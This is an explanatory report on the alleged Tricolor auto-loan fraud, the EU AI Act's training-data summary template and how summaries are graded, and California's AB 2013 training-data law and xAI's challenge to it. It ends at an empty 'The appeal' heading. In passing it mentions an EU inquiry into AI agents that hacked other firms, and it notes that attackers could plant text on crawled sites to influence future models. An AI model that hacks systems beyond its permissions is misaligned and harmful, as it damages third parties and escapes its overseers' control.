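Tricolor sold used cars from more than 60 dealerships, mostly in Texas and California, and lent customers the money to buy them. Many customers had little or no credit history. Banks and other lenders financed these loans through "warehouse" facilities, which are short-term credit secured by the loans. Once Tricolor had enough loans, it securitized them and repaid the warehouse lenders with the bond buyers' money. By June 2025 it had completed eight rated securitizations worth about $1.9 billion and five unrated ones worth about $545 million, according to the rating agency KBRA.

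Federal prosecutors allege that Tricolor's executives defrauded its lenders and investors from about 2018. By August 2025, the company had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only about $1.4 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*).

Part of the gap allegedly came from double pledging, which means promising the same loan to more than one lender or bond deal. Suppose two lenders each advance $12,000 against one car loan worth $15,000. The company now owes $24,000 on $15,000 of collateral. The borrower and the car are real, the payments may arrive on time, and everything in each lender's file may be correct except the statement that nobody else has a claim on the loan.

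*SEC* (Smith, 2026), a news report on the regulator's civil suit, describes one alleged instance in which Jerome Kollar, Tricolor's chief financial officer, told an employee on 17 June 2025 to put the same 3,225 loans into two securitizations, one issued in 2022 and the other that month.

The executives also allegedly passed off bad loans as good ones. Lenders would not advance money on loans more than 60 days late, so Kollar and a colleague edited the late-payment fields by hand. Some of these loans were so late that Tricolor had already written them off. In 2022 Kollar allegedly told the founder and chief executive, Daniel Chu, that the edits had brought in an extra $1.3 million. InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses Tricolor executives of hiding $800 million collateral hole* (2026) reports the SEC's claim that the company also invented loans using faked vehicle identification numbers.

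When lenders sent auditors, the executives allegedly forged the supporting records. Cadwalader's *Money For Nothing* (2026), a law firm's summary of the indictment, describes how they typed fake customer payments into the loan ledgers and changed the records of which lender each loan belonged to. An auditor who compared Tricolor's reports with its books would therefore have found that they matched.

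A forensic firm working for the bankruptcy trustee has since examined the loans sold to the bond trusts. Its results appear in the investors' lawsuit, which Cadwalader's *Colorblind?* (2026) summarizes. The firm counted 31,408 double-pledged loans recorded at $548 million and 6,960 fictitious loans recorded at $135 million. Together these were about 31 percent of the $2.2 billion in loans that the trusts should have received. The $2.2 billion counts only loans sold to the trusts, while the prosecutors' similar figure covers all the collateral Tricolor had pledged by August 2025.

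### How lenders noticed

The discovery began with loan balances that did not fall. Each payment on an ordinary car loan covers that month's interest and repays part of the principal. On a hypothetical four-year loan of $15,000 at 20 percent interest, the monthly payment is about $456, and six payments reduce the balance by about $1,290. If a file lists that loan as current for six months but the balance stays at $15,000, at least one entry is wrong.

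Bloomberg's *Tricolor Founder Chu Charged With Alleged Fraud, DOJ Says* (2025) reports that a junior analyst at Waterfall, an asset manager, first detected problems in Tricolor's data. JPMorgan's bankers then tracked down Chu, Tricolor's founder, in Italy. Smith reports that, according to the SEC's complaint, an analyst found Tricolor was reporting $63 million of loans as current although borrowers had paid nothing on them for 180 days.

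In August 2025 the executives discussed how to explain this. Prosecutors allege that Chu said on a recorded call that it would be a problem if an auditor asked them to "pull this up on your screen." He told one lender that a system fault was to blame. On another call the executives joked that Chu had calmed a lender by arguing that real fraudsters would not have been stupid enough to leave the balances unchanged.

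One financial institution then went through Tricolor's books and found about $365.5 million in loans pledged twice to its securitizations. The warehouse lenders stopped lending, and Tricolor filed for bankruptcy on 10 September 2025.

KBRA (2025) cut all 34 of its outstanding ratings on seven Tricolor deals to default in December, after the trusts missed three monthly interest payments. It then withdrew the ratings because it lacked the information to maintain them. The plaintiffs say their bonds traded at or above face value before the bankruptcy and now trade at less than 10 percent of face value.

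### What the courts have and have not established

Kollar and Ameryn Seibold, a finance executive, pleaded guilty to fraud on 16 December 2025. David Goodgame, the former chief operating officer, pleaded guilty in 2026, and all three are cooperating with prosecutors. Their pleas establish that executives committed fraud at Tricolor, but not Chu's part in it or every figure in the indictment.

Chu has pleaded not guilty to eight counts, and his trial is due to begin on 25 January 2027. In August 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the most serious charge, running a continuing financial crimes enterprise, which carries a minimum sentence of 10 years. Chu has also asked the court to exclude evidence from searches of his communications, according to Law360's *Ex-Tricolor CEO Says Feds Botched Warrants In Fraud Case*.

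The SEC sued Chu, Kollar and Seibold on 18 August 2026. According to the SEC's *Daniel Chu; Jerome Kollar; Ameryn Seibold* (2026), Tricolor told investors that the loans were free of other claims when the defendants knew that many were or soon would be double-pledged. More than $945 million of bond principal remained unpaid when Tricolor went bankrupt. Chu's lawyer called the suit a "rehash" of earlier allegations and said many of them were inaccurate.

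The investors are suing several of Tricolor's warehouse lenders, along with the lenders' affiliates that underwrote the bonds, over what the banks knew. They allege that a 2022 audit found that Tricolor lacked the controls to keep its loan data accurate. They also allege that a 2024 audit found seriously late accounts listed as eligible collateral, and that Tricolor's obstruction kept the auditor from testing for double pledging. The auditor recommended further investigation, which the lenders allegedly did not pursue.

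The plaintiffs also point to a conflict of interest. The warehouse lenders had more data than the bond buyers and got their money back when the bonds sold, so a lender that doubted the data could lose money by speaking up. But JPMorgan, Barclays and Fifth Third also faced significant losses on Tricolor, which suggests that they did not know how bad the problem was. Prosecutors treat the lenders as victims and allege that Chu planned to win a better settlement by accusing the banks of ignoring warning signs. The court must still decide whether the banks should have acted on the audits.

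### Which checks applied and why they failed

Tricolor appears to have sold its bonds outside SEC registration, probably under Rule 144A. Tricolor Auto Receivables 2 LLC's *Form ABS-15G* (2024), filed by the company that transferred Tricolor's loans to the trusts, carries the label "Unregistered Entity", and investors in the later deals received offering memoranda, the usual documents in private sales. If Tricolor did sell the bonds that way, it did not have to publish loan-level data under Schedule AL, and the requirements for the issuer's review, the certification and the independent reviewer did not apply.

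The rules on buy-back demands and outside due diligence did apply. Tricolor reported an outside firm's findings in its form, so it complied with the due diligence rule at least once. But investors had no reason to demand that Tricolor buy back loans they believed were sound. Risk retention also applied, but it only weakly deters this kind of fraud, because a sponsor that keeps 5 percent of a deal can still collect cash for most of a loan that does not exist.

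Registration might have helped, though probably not much. Public loan files would have let far more people notice the unchanging balances. The three checks reserved for registered deals look less useful against this kind of fraud. The company would have reviewed its own pool, and executives willing to forge payment records might also have signed a false certificate. The independent reviewer could have started only after reported late payments passed the trigger, and the executives were allegedly hiding late payments.

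Each alleged falsehood would have conflicted with some record outside Tricolor's control. The matches in this table are inferences from the allegations.

| Alleged falsehood | Outside record that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| A loan pledged to one lender only | Other lenders' lists of the loans pledged to them |
| A late loan reported as current | Bank statements showing what borrowers had paid |
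| A loan on a car that did not exist | State vehicle title records |
| A sold car still listed as stock | The title in the new owner's name |

The 2024 auditor reportedly made one such comparison and could not match some recorded repayments with Tricolor's bank records, which was a clearer warning than anything in the loan files.

The unchanging balances could be detected without an outside record because they were inconsistent with the rest of the data. Automated checks might have caught this if someone had designed them to look for it. A more careful forger would have lowered the balances each month. Checks within a file can reveal false data, but confirming that the data is true requires matching it with an independent record, which outsiders lack for most training data.

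Finding a double-pledged loan also requires comparing several lenders' lists. Tricolor's warehouse lenders allegedly received vehicle identification numbers several times a month, which would have made the comparison simple if they had pooled their lists. The public could not do the same with registered car deals, because Schedule AL requires a car's make, model and year but not its identification number. Leaving out the number makes borrowers harder to identify, but it also hides cases where one car backs two bonds.

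## Public summaries of training data under the EU AI Act

Outsiders have no independent record of most training data, so they depend on what developers publish. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires firms to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train any general-purpose AI model (one that can do many kinds of task) that they put on the EU market. The duty covers free and open-source models, which the Act exempts from some other requirements.

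The European Commission published a mandatory template for the summary on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish summaries took effect. It had received more than 430 responses to a consultation the year before. The law firm Slaughter and May described the template as a new battleground in *How to train your GPAI model*, its note on an earlier draft ("GPAI" means general-purpose AI). Developers had become more reluctant to reveal their data, while rightsholders wanted more transparency.

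### What a developer must fill in

| Part of the template | What the developer must give |
|---|---|
| Provider and model | Contact details, the model's exact name, the date it reached the EU market, and any earlier model it modifies |
| General characteristics | Whether the data is text, images, audio or video, a size band for each, the types of content, the languages, and the date of the newest data |
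| Public datasets | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the others |
| Licensed datasets | Whether the developer has licences from rightsholders or their representatives, and for which kinds of data |
| Other private datasets | The names of the main ones if they are publicly known, and otherwise a general description |
| Scraped websites | The names, purposes and behaviour of its crawlers, the collection dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domains |
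| User data | Whether it trained on conversations with the model or on data from its other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated training material |
| Other sources | A description of anything else, such as books it scanned or examples it paid people to write |
| Copyright | How it identified and respected rightsholders' opt-outs |
| Illegal content | A general description of the steps it took to remove it |

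The size bands are broad. Text is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), with bands of under 1 billion, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. A collection of 2 billion tokens therefore falls in the same band as one of 9 trillion, which is 4,500 times as large. The middle band runs from 1 million to 1 billion for images and from 10,000 to 1 million hours for audio and video.

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of all the public data of the same kind that the developer used, so at most 33 datasets of any one kind can count as large. Suppose a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text, including a downloadable collection of books with 250 billion tokens. The collection is 2.5 percent of the total, so the developer doesn't have to name it, though at about 130,000 tokens per novel it could hold about 1.9 million novels. The Commission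 does bar developers from splitting a dataset to get below the threshold.

For scraped websites, the developer ranks the domains by how much content it took from each and lists the top 10 percent. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For 200,000 scraped domains, a large firm would list 20,000 and a small one 1,000.

MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports uncertainty about the scope of this list. The template's wording could mean a tenth of all domains or only the largest domains that together supply a tenth of the content. The second reading might limit the list to a few huge sites. The European Commission's FAQ refers to the "top 10% of all domains", which supports the first reading.

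European law lets developers copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out. One common way to opt out is robots.txt, a file listing the pages of a site that crawlers should avoid. In the copyright field, the developer must describe which opt-out methods it respected and disclose whether it signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that includes respecting opt-outs.

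If the developer trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

### What the template leaves out, and why

A developer doesn't have to list individual works or web pages, name the firms that licensed data to it, or give the proportions in which it mixed its sources. It also doesn't have to disclose how it selected data to make the model more capable.

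The European Commission based these limits partly on the wording of the Act. Recital 107, which explains the law's purpose, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". The Commission concluded that a list of works would go beyond a summary. It also had to weigh rightsholders' ability to enforce their rights against the protection of trade secrets, and it required specific details only where people need them to use their rights.

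Developers must reveal the most about free public datasets, because these are already open to everyone. They must reveal the least about licensed data, because the rightsholders are parties to the licences and already know about them. This argument is weaker when a publisher or collecting society signs for thousands of authors, who may never learn which developers received their books. The rule on other private datasets is weaker still, because a developer has to name one only if its use is already publicly known, and so can avoid naming a purchase by keeping it secret.

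If a rightsholder asks whether a developer scraped a domain that is not on the list, the Commission recommends that the developer answer but does not require it. A novelist whose work appeared on a small website may therefore have no right under the template to find out whether the developer copied it.

Civil society groups had wanted more disclosure. The think tank Open Future had proposed a blueprint for the summaries, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* credits the Commission with adopting the blueprint's categories of data and covering every stage of training. But Open Future had wanted exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and the Commission replaced them with broad ranges.

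Even exact figures might leave questions unanswered. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that knowing what a dataset contains doesn't explain why the developer chose it. Outsiders also don't know how the companies' crawlers prioritise pages. According to research that Orr cites, crawlers' priorities can favour older, well-linked English-language sites run by institutions. This matters to a business customer who wants to know whose language and circumstances the data reflects, but the template's field on crawler behaviour doesn't clearly cover how crawlers prioritise pages.

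### New models, old models and modified models

Developers must publish a summary by the time a new model reaches the EU market. For models already on the market before 2 August 2025, the deadline is 2 August 2027. If a developer cannot find some of the information for an older model, or finding it would take disproportionate effort, it may leave a gap but must explain why. The ECB similarly accepted gaps in loan data, but required banks to choose the reason from a fixed list.

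A firm that modifies an existing model has to describe only the data it added and link to the original model's summary, if there is one. Until August 2027, this could leave nearly all of a modified model's training text without a summary. For example, a developer might release a modified version of a 2024 model in 2026 and describe only the added data, while the original still has no summary.

### How researchers grade the summaries

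Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, turned the template into 242 questions. For example, the field for the developer's name and contact details became two questions, one for each. An evaluator scores each answer 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if partly sufficient and 0 if insufficient, and the questions the researchers consider more important get more weight.

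Each question tests one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness score, which is meant to show whether people could act on the information. The researchers score each section of the template, combine the sections into two overall percentages and convert these to letter grades from A+ to F. They leave out questions that don't apply, such as those about synthetic data for a model trained without any.

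A search in January 2026 found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None of the biggest developers had published one. Apertus, from the public-minded Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 92.9 percent for transparency and 97.1 percent for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33.3 and 24.5 percent. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information."

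SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows how the scores come about.

| Section | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The document itself | 69.0% | 58.0% |
| General information | 73.5% | 90.9% |
| Public datasets | 96.1% | 100% |
| Private datasets | 100% | not applicable |
| Scraped websites | 100% | not applicable |
| User data | 100% | not applicable |
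| Synthetic and other data | 60.0% | 0% |
| Copyright and illegal content | 92.0% | 100% |
| Overall | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |

Hugging Face lost points for publishing the summary as an interactive web page that was hard to save. In the section on synthetic data, it omitted the field for AI models available on the market and put that information in the next field. Its list of public datasets scored well. SmolLM3 was a modification of an earlier model, and the summary did not describe that model's data. The researchers took no points off for this because they were unsure how the law treated such cases.

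Three features of the method limit what can be concluded from the grades. The evaluators count optional fields as if they were required, to reward developers who go further, so a summary that meets the law exactly can still lose points. They also cannot see the training data, so a "correctness" score does not mean that they have confirmed the answers. Finally, the scoring favours developers with less to explain. Bria AI scored 94.7 percent for usefulness with a model trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little. The researchers acknowledge that they had not yet tested the scheme with rightsholders or regulators.

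### From five summaries to eighty

More developers published summaries as enforcement approached. On 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's powers took effect, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported a new search by the same team, based at Trinity College Dublin. AI Accountability Lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries. The team has graded 64 of them and judges that another 46 models should have a summary but don't. The table gives the tracker's results for some developers.

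| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A to A+ | A+ | 0 |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ to A | A+ | 0 |
| Bria AI | 2 | B+ | A+ | 1 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | 8 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |

The count of 46 may be too high, because a model may not need its own summary if it is only a variant of one that has a summary. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team could not tell whether Luna was the base model for Sol. The count may also be too low, because the list of missing summaries includes no models from Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies that, the team wrote in August, had published nothing. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have published summaries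 since then.

The team's August findings explain most of the low grades:

- No developer had listed the websites it scraped, although the template explicitly asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, but Anthropic's summary had no list of domains that could help anyone check.
- Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. The archive changes with each crawl, so readers cannot look up which pages the developer had.
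- Some companies, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. A website owner needs the name to block a particular crawler.
- Some answers were too vague to test. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which doesn't reveal whether it did so for the model in question.
- Google covered whole families of models with one document, even though it had trained them differently. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries, which often showed important differences between related models.

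Several summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation, and the researchers sometimes had to follow a series of links to reach a summary. The Commission could fix this by running a central website for all summaries, as Blankvoort and colleagues recommend. Loan files are easier to find because American issuers have to put them on EDGAR.

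AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI's training data summary for GPT-5.5 a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The summary's general information section scores 90.9 percent for usefulness and 67.4 percent for transparency, which combines consistency (100 percent), correctness (94), completeness (68) and clarity (47.5). The paper describes transparency as a plain average of these four scores, which would be about 77 percent, so the tracker apparently gives more weight to qualities with more questions or more heavily weighted questions.

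The grade may already be out of date. The team evaluated GPT-5.5 on 9 July, using a version that OpenAI had last updated on 26 June. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, though OpenAI still labels it version 1. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2, dated 30 July, opens with almost identical wording.

### The developers' side

Developers had some reason to be slow at first. The template came out only days before the duty applied, and the dispute over the domain list shows that one of its central requirements was unclear. In January 2026 Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv they were still working out what the rules required, according to Blankvoort and colleagues.

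Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, answer that small teams had published good summaries, so well-funded companies could too. That is fair for fields such as a crawler's name, but the two groups face different tasks. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative could mostly name public datasets, and the usefulness questions about scraping did not apply to their models. A company that runs its own crawlers and trains on data from its own products has far more to describe and could lose more by disclosing it.

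Trade secrecy is the best-known reason for withholding details. Training data was one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets when the law was passed, according to Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024). A ranked list of domains would show a competitor which sources a developer found worth collecting. xAI, which is fighting a similar law in California, argues that such disclosure takes its trade secrets. But the Commission has already made large concessions to this concern by letting developers withhold their data mix, licence partners and methods of selecting data.

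Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to be vague. Orr argues that the lawsuits have rewarded secrecy, because a detailed summary could give plaintiffs evidence. The AI Accountability Lab found that none of the data sources then at issue in AI lawsuits appeared in any summary. Avoiding lawsuits is a poor justification for vagueness under the AI Act, because one of the summary's stated purposes is to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

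Security is also an argument against disclosure, but only for part of the template. Attackers who knew exactly which small sites a crawler visits could plant text there to influence the next model, which is a good reason not to publish a full list of pages. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the version of Common Crawl used, which is already fixed and public, or the crawler's name, which website owners need to opt out.

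Developers' best defence is the wording of the duty. The Act requires a "summary", which under Recital 107 should be simple and may take narrative form. A developer can argue that general answers satisfy this, and that the researchers' low grades reflect standards the law does not set. That may be right for some fields, but it is harder to argue for the domain list, because the template sets a percentage and the Commission treats use of the template as mandatory.

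### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not penalize a developer that published no summary. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million for companies with turnover below €500 million.

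Training data summaries were not expected to be the AI Office's first priority. Just before its powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the office would probably begin with safety and security. It ended up pursuing copyright at the same time. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

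More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with European copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying.

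This approach seems likely to catch missing summaries sooner than vague ones. A developer that publishes a vague summary and answers the letters it receives would fall outside the group Virkkunen described. That could change, because the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. A rightsholder could presumably use the complaint tool to object that a summary lacks its list of domains.

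As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have fined nobody over a training data summary. Its most prominent inquiry, into OpenAI and Anthropic, concerns AI agents that hacked other firms, not the two companies' summaries (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Even a complete summary would help a rightsholder only as far as copyright law allows. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that the EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule in case C-250/25 on how to interpret the text and data mining exception. The Commission is also preparing a review of the copyright directive that contains the exception. If the Court reads the exception broadly, a rightsholder who finds her website on a developer's list may have a claim only if she opted out before the site was crawled.

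## California's training data law and the xAI lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Unlike the EU's law, it provides no template, names no regulator and sets no penalty. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Three days earlier, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and developer of the chatbot Grok, had sued to stop the state from enforcing it. The case tests how much an American state can make developers reveal. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

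### What the law requires

The law defines a developer as any person or organisation that builds a generative AI system (one that produces text, images or other content) for the public, or substantially modifies one. Modifications, including further training, are substantial if they materially change what the system does or how well it does it. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's note, warns that companies adapting another firm's model may be covered. Shen and colleagues instead read a late amendment as limiting the duty to the original developer.

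The law covers systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones. It has no exemption for small companies or for models that anyone can download, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. It exempts systems used only for security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft in American airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to federal bodies.

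Developers must post documentation on their own websites, including a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), a legal blog post with long extracts from the court's ruling, sets out the twelve topics it must cover:

1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose
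3. The number of data points, which may be a range or, for datasets that keep changing, an estimate
4. The types of data points
5. Whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers that does not identify individuals
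9. Whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. When the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

Six of the twelve items that California's law requires developers to address begin with "whether", and a developer could answer most of those with one word. An illustrator may learn of a source and time period worth checking, but not whether her drawings were used to train a model.

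The vagueness came from bargaining over the bill. The January 2024 version required "a description" of the data. Shen and colleagues recount that opponents said this was technically difficult and would expose trade secrets, and a committee changed it to "a high-level summary". Later amendments let developers give dataset sizes as ranges and limited the law to generative AI. The bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to be able to "compare competing systems and services", according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*.

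### Who could enforce it

California would likely enforce the disclosure rule through its Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general sue businesses over unlawful practices, according to an analysis for the state Assembly. The state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor and enforce the rule, Popular AI reports.

The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what a court counts as one violation. A developer with faulty summaries for 20 systems would owe at most $50,000 if each system counted as one violation. If each of a million Californian users counted as one, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. No court appears to have decided how to count violations under AB 2013.

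Private parties can sue under the same law, but only if the failure to disclose cost them money. They can win a court order or restitution, but not penalties. A novelist would have to show that she lost money because the developer did not disclose its use of copyrighted books, rather than because it used hers, so a copyright suit would usually serve her better.

As in the EU, fear of lawsuits discourages detailed disclosure. Shen and colleagues argue that a company may rationally break the disclosure law to avoid copyright or privacy claims. Johnston notes in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic faces a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data. That is 600,000 times the maximum penalty for a single violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

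### What developers have posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in fewer than 300 words. Anthropic's document is longer and addresses each topic separately. The table compares their answers on nine topics. For Anthropic's document, it relies on accounts by Goodwin and by Johnston, a critic of the AI companies.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
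|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, and human trainers and researchers | The public web through its own crawler, commercial suppliers, labelling services, users who opted in, and internally generated data |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens | Billions of tokens |
| Types | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data |
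| Intellectual property | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain | Some data may be under others' rights, and some is in the public domain |
| Personal information | May be present, though OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | Present "incidentally" in web data |
| Aggregate consumer information | May be present | May be present if the web pages or acquired datasets contain it |
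| Processing | "A variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy | Some detail, including tools that obscure sensitive data |
| Collection period | From about 2018, still continuing | Varies by model, with a referral to each model's own documentation |
| First use | 2021 | No date |

Neither company names a dataset. OpenAI reports "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content", and Anthropic reports "billions of tokens of text data, images, and multimedia content". Johnston points out that Meta trained Llama 3, a 2024 model, on 15 trillion tokens. If Anthropic's data is of similar size, it contains thousands of billions of tokens, which few readers would guess from "billions".

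The missing dates are a clearer failure. Anthropic refers readers to its model documentation for the collection period, but Johnston found neither that period nor a date of first use in the document for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI gives a single year of first use for all the datasets behind all its systems, so a reader cannot tell which datasets were used to train which model.

Johnston also argues that Anthropic left out sources. In 2024 the company hired a manager to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, yet its training data disclosure mentions neither scanned books nor the pirated collections revealed in litigation. Anthropic might classify the scanned books as data from commercial suppliers. The law also covers only data used to develop a system, and downloading a collection does not prove that a released model was trained on it.

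An AI-text detector classified the whole Anthropic document as machine-written, and Johnston doubts that writing it taught the company anything about its own data. The European loan data suggested that banks benefited partly from having to compile their records. Developers are unlikely to benefit in the same way, whoever writes their disclosures, because they can address most of the topics California requires without looking anything up.

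Google's statement is about as brief as OpenAI's and covers its generative AI services from advertising to YouTube, according to Shen and colleagues. It states more directly that some datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information. xAI (2025) published its disclosure in a framework document mainly about catastrophic risks. Like the others, it names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Goodwin, Johnston, and Shen and colleagues do not discuss any disclosure from Meta.

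The same companies disclose more under the EU's template. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the data for one model and its later releases, whereas the California page covers everything OpenAI offers. The EU summaries have also received poor grades, but a fixed form at least makes missing answers visible.

### The trade-secret argument

xAI asked the federal court in Los Angeles for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the lawsuit. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. As Loring (2026), a lawyer, points out, he did not rule that the law was constitutional.

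The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be such property. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claimed three kinds of trade secret: where its data comes from, how much it has, and how it cleans the data. As an example, it said that many developers train on legal data from court websites, but one that also uses a less obvious source, such as the Government Publishing Office, has an advantage until its rivals find out.

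xAI argued that publication destroys a secret completely, so California would be taking the property outright. It also argued that the law upset reasonable expectations, because it began investing in early 2023 and the bill appeared only in January 2024. Finally, it objected that a developer cannot mark anything as confidential. Other disclosure laws have officials decide case by case whether the public needs the information.

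California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI had not identified any secret it would have to publish. xAI's conduct supports California's argument, since the company had already posted a limited disclosure that it said gave away no secrets. It feared that the state might find that disclosure insufficient. Bernal wrote that the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that xAI would probably succeed, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

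xAI has also published an EU training summary for its model Grok 4.5, which Kieran Maynard describes as a record of source categories and broad size bands. It can evidently describe its data in general terms when a law requires it. That does not make a more detailed account harmless, and xAI told the appeals court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect.

### The free-speech argument

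The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak. How easily a state can compel speech depends on the test a court applies.

| Test | What the rule must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | It serves a compelling interest and fits that interest closely |
| *Central Hudson* | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | The required statements are factual and uncontroversial, and the duty is not unjustified or unduly burdensome |

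xAI wanted strict scrutiny. It relied on a 2024 ruling, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied that test to a law making social media companies report on their content policies. It also argued that the exemptions favour some viewpoints over others, and that a law meant to expose bias in training data puts pressure on what models say.

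Bernal instead treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they inform people who are choosing a product. For example, a consumer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions, which is not a political concern. Bernal found nothing in the law that regulates a model's output. He thought the law might well pass the *Zauderer* test but applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

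xAI also argued that consumers care how a model performs, not what it learned from, and that only competitors have the expertise to use the data. Bernal answered that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could make use of the information. But he added that curiosity alone usually does not justify a disclosure rule, and that further evidence might show the summaries to be of little use. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end.

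The documents posted so far help xAI on this point. Nearly every developer reports public data, third-party data and possibly some copyrighted material, so consumers cannot choose between developers on that basis. If such disclosures satisfy the law, it imposes little burden but also does little for consumers. Requiring more would help consumers more, but it would also help the competitors xAI is worried about.

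### The vagueness argument

A law must give people fair notice of what it requires. xAI complained that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that a developer cannot know whether its summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". The summary must cover the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them. The law refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which is a broader category.

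Bernal thought the list of topics made up for the loose phrase "high-level summary". xAI had used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint, and an incomplete list is not necessarily vague. He left the question of how training data differs from development data until there was more evidence. He also declined to decide whether a developer must report on systems it licenses from others, because xAI had not shown that it licensed any.

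### The appeal

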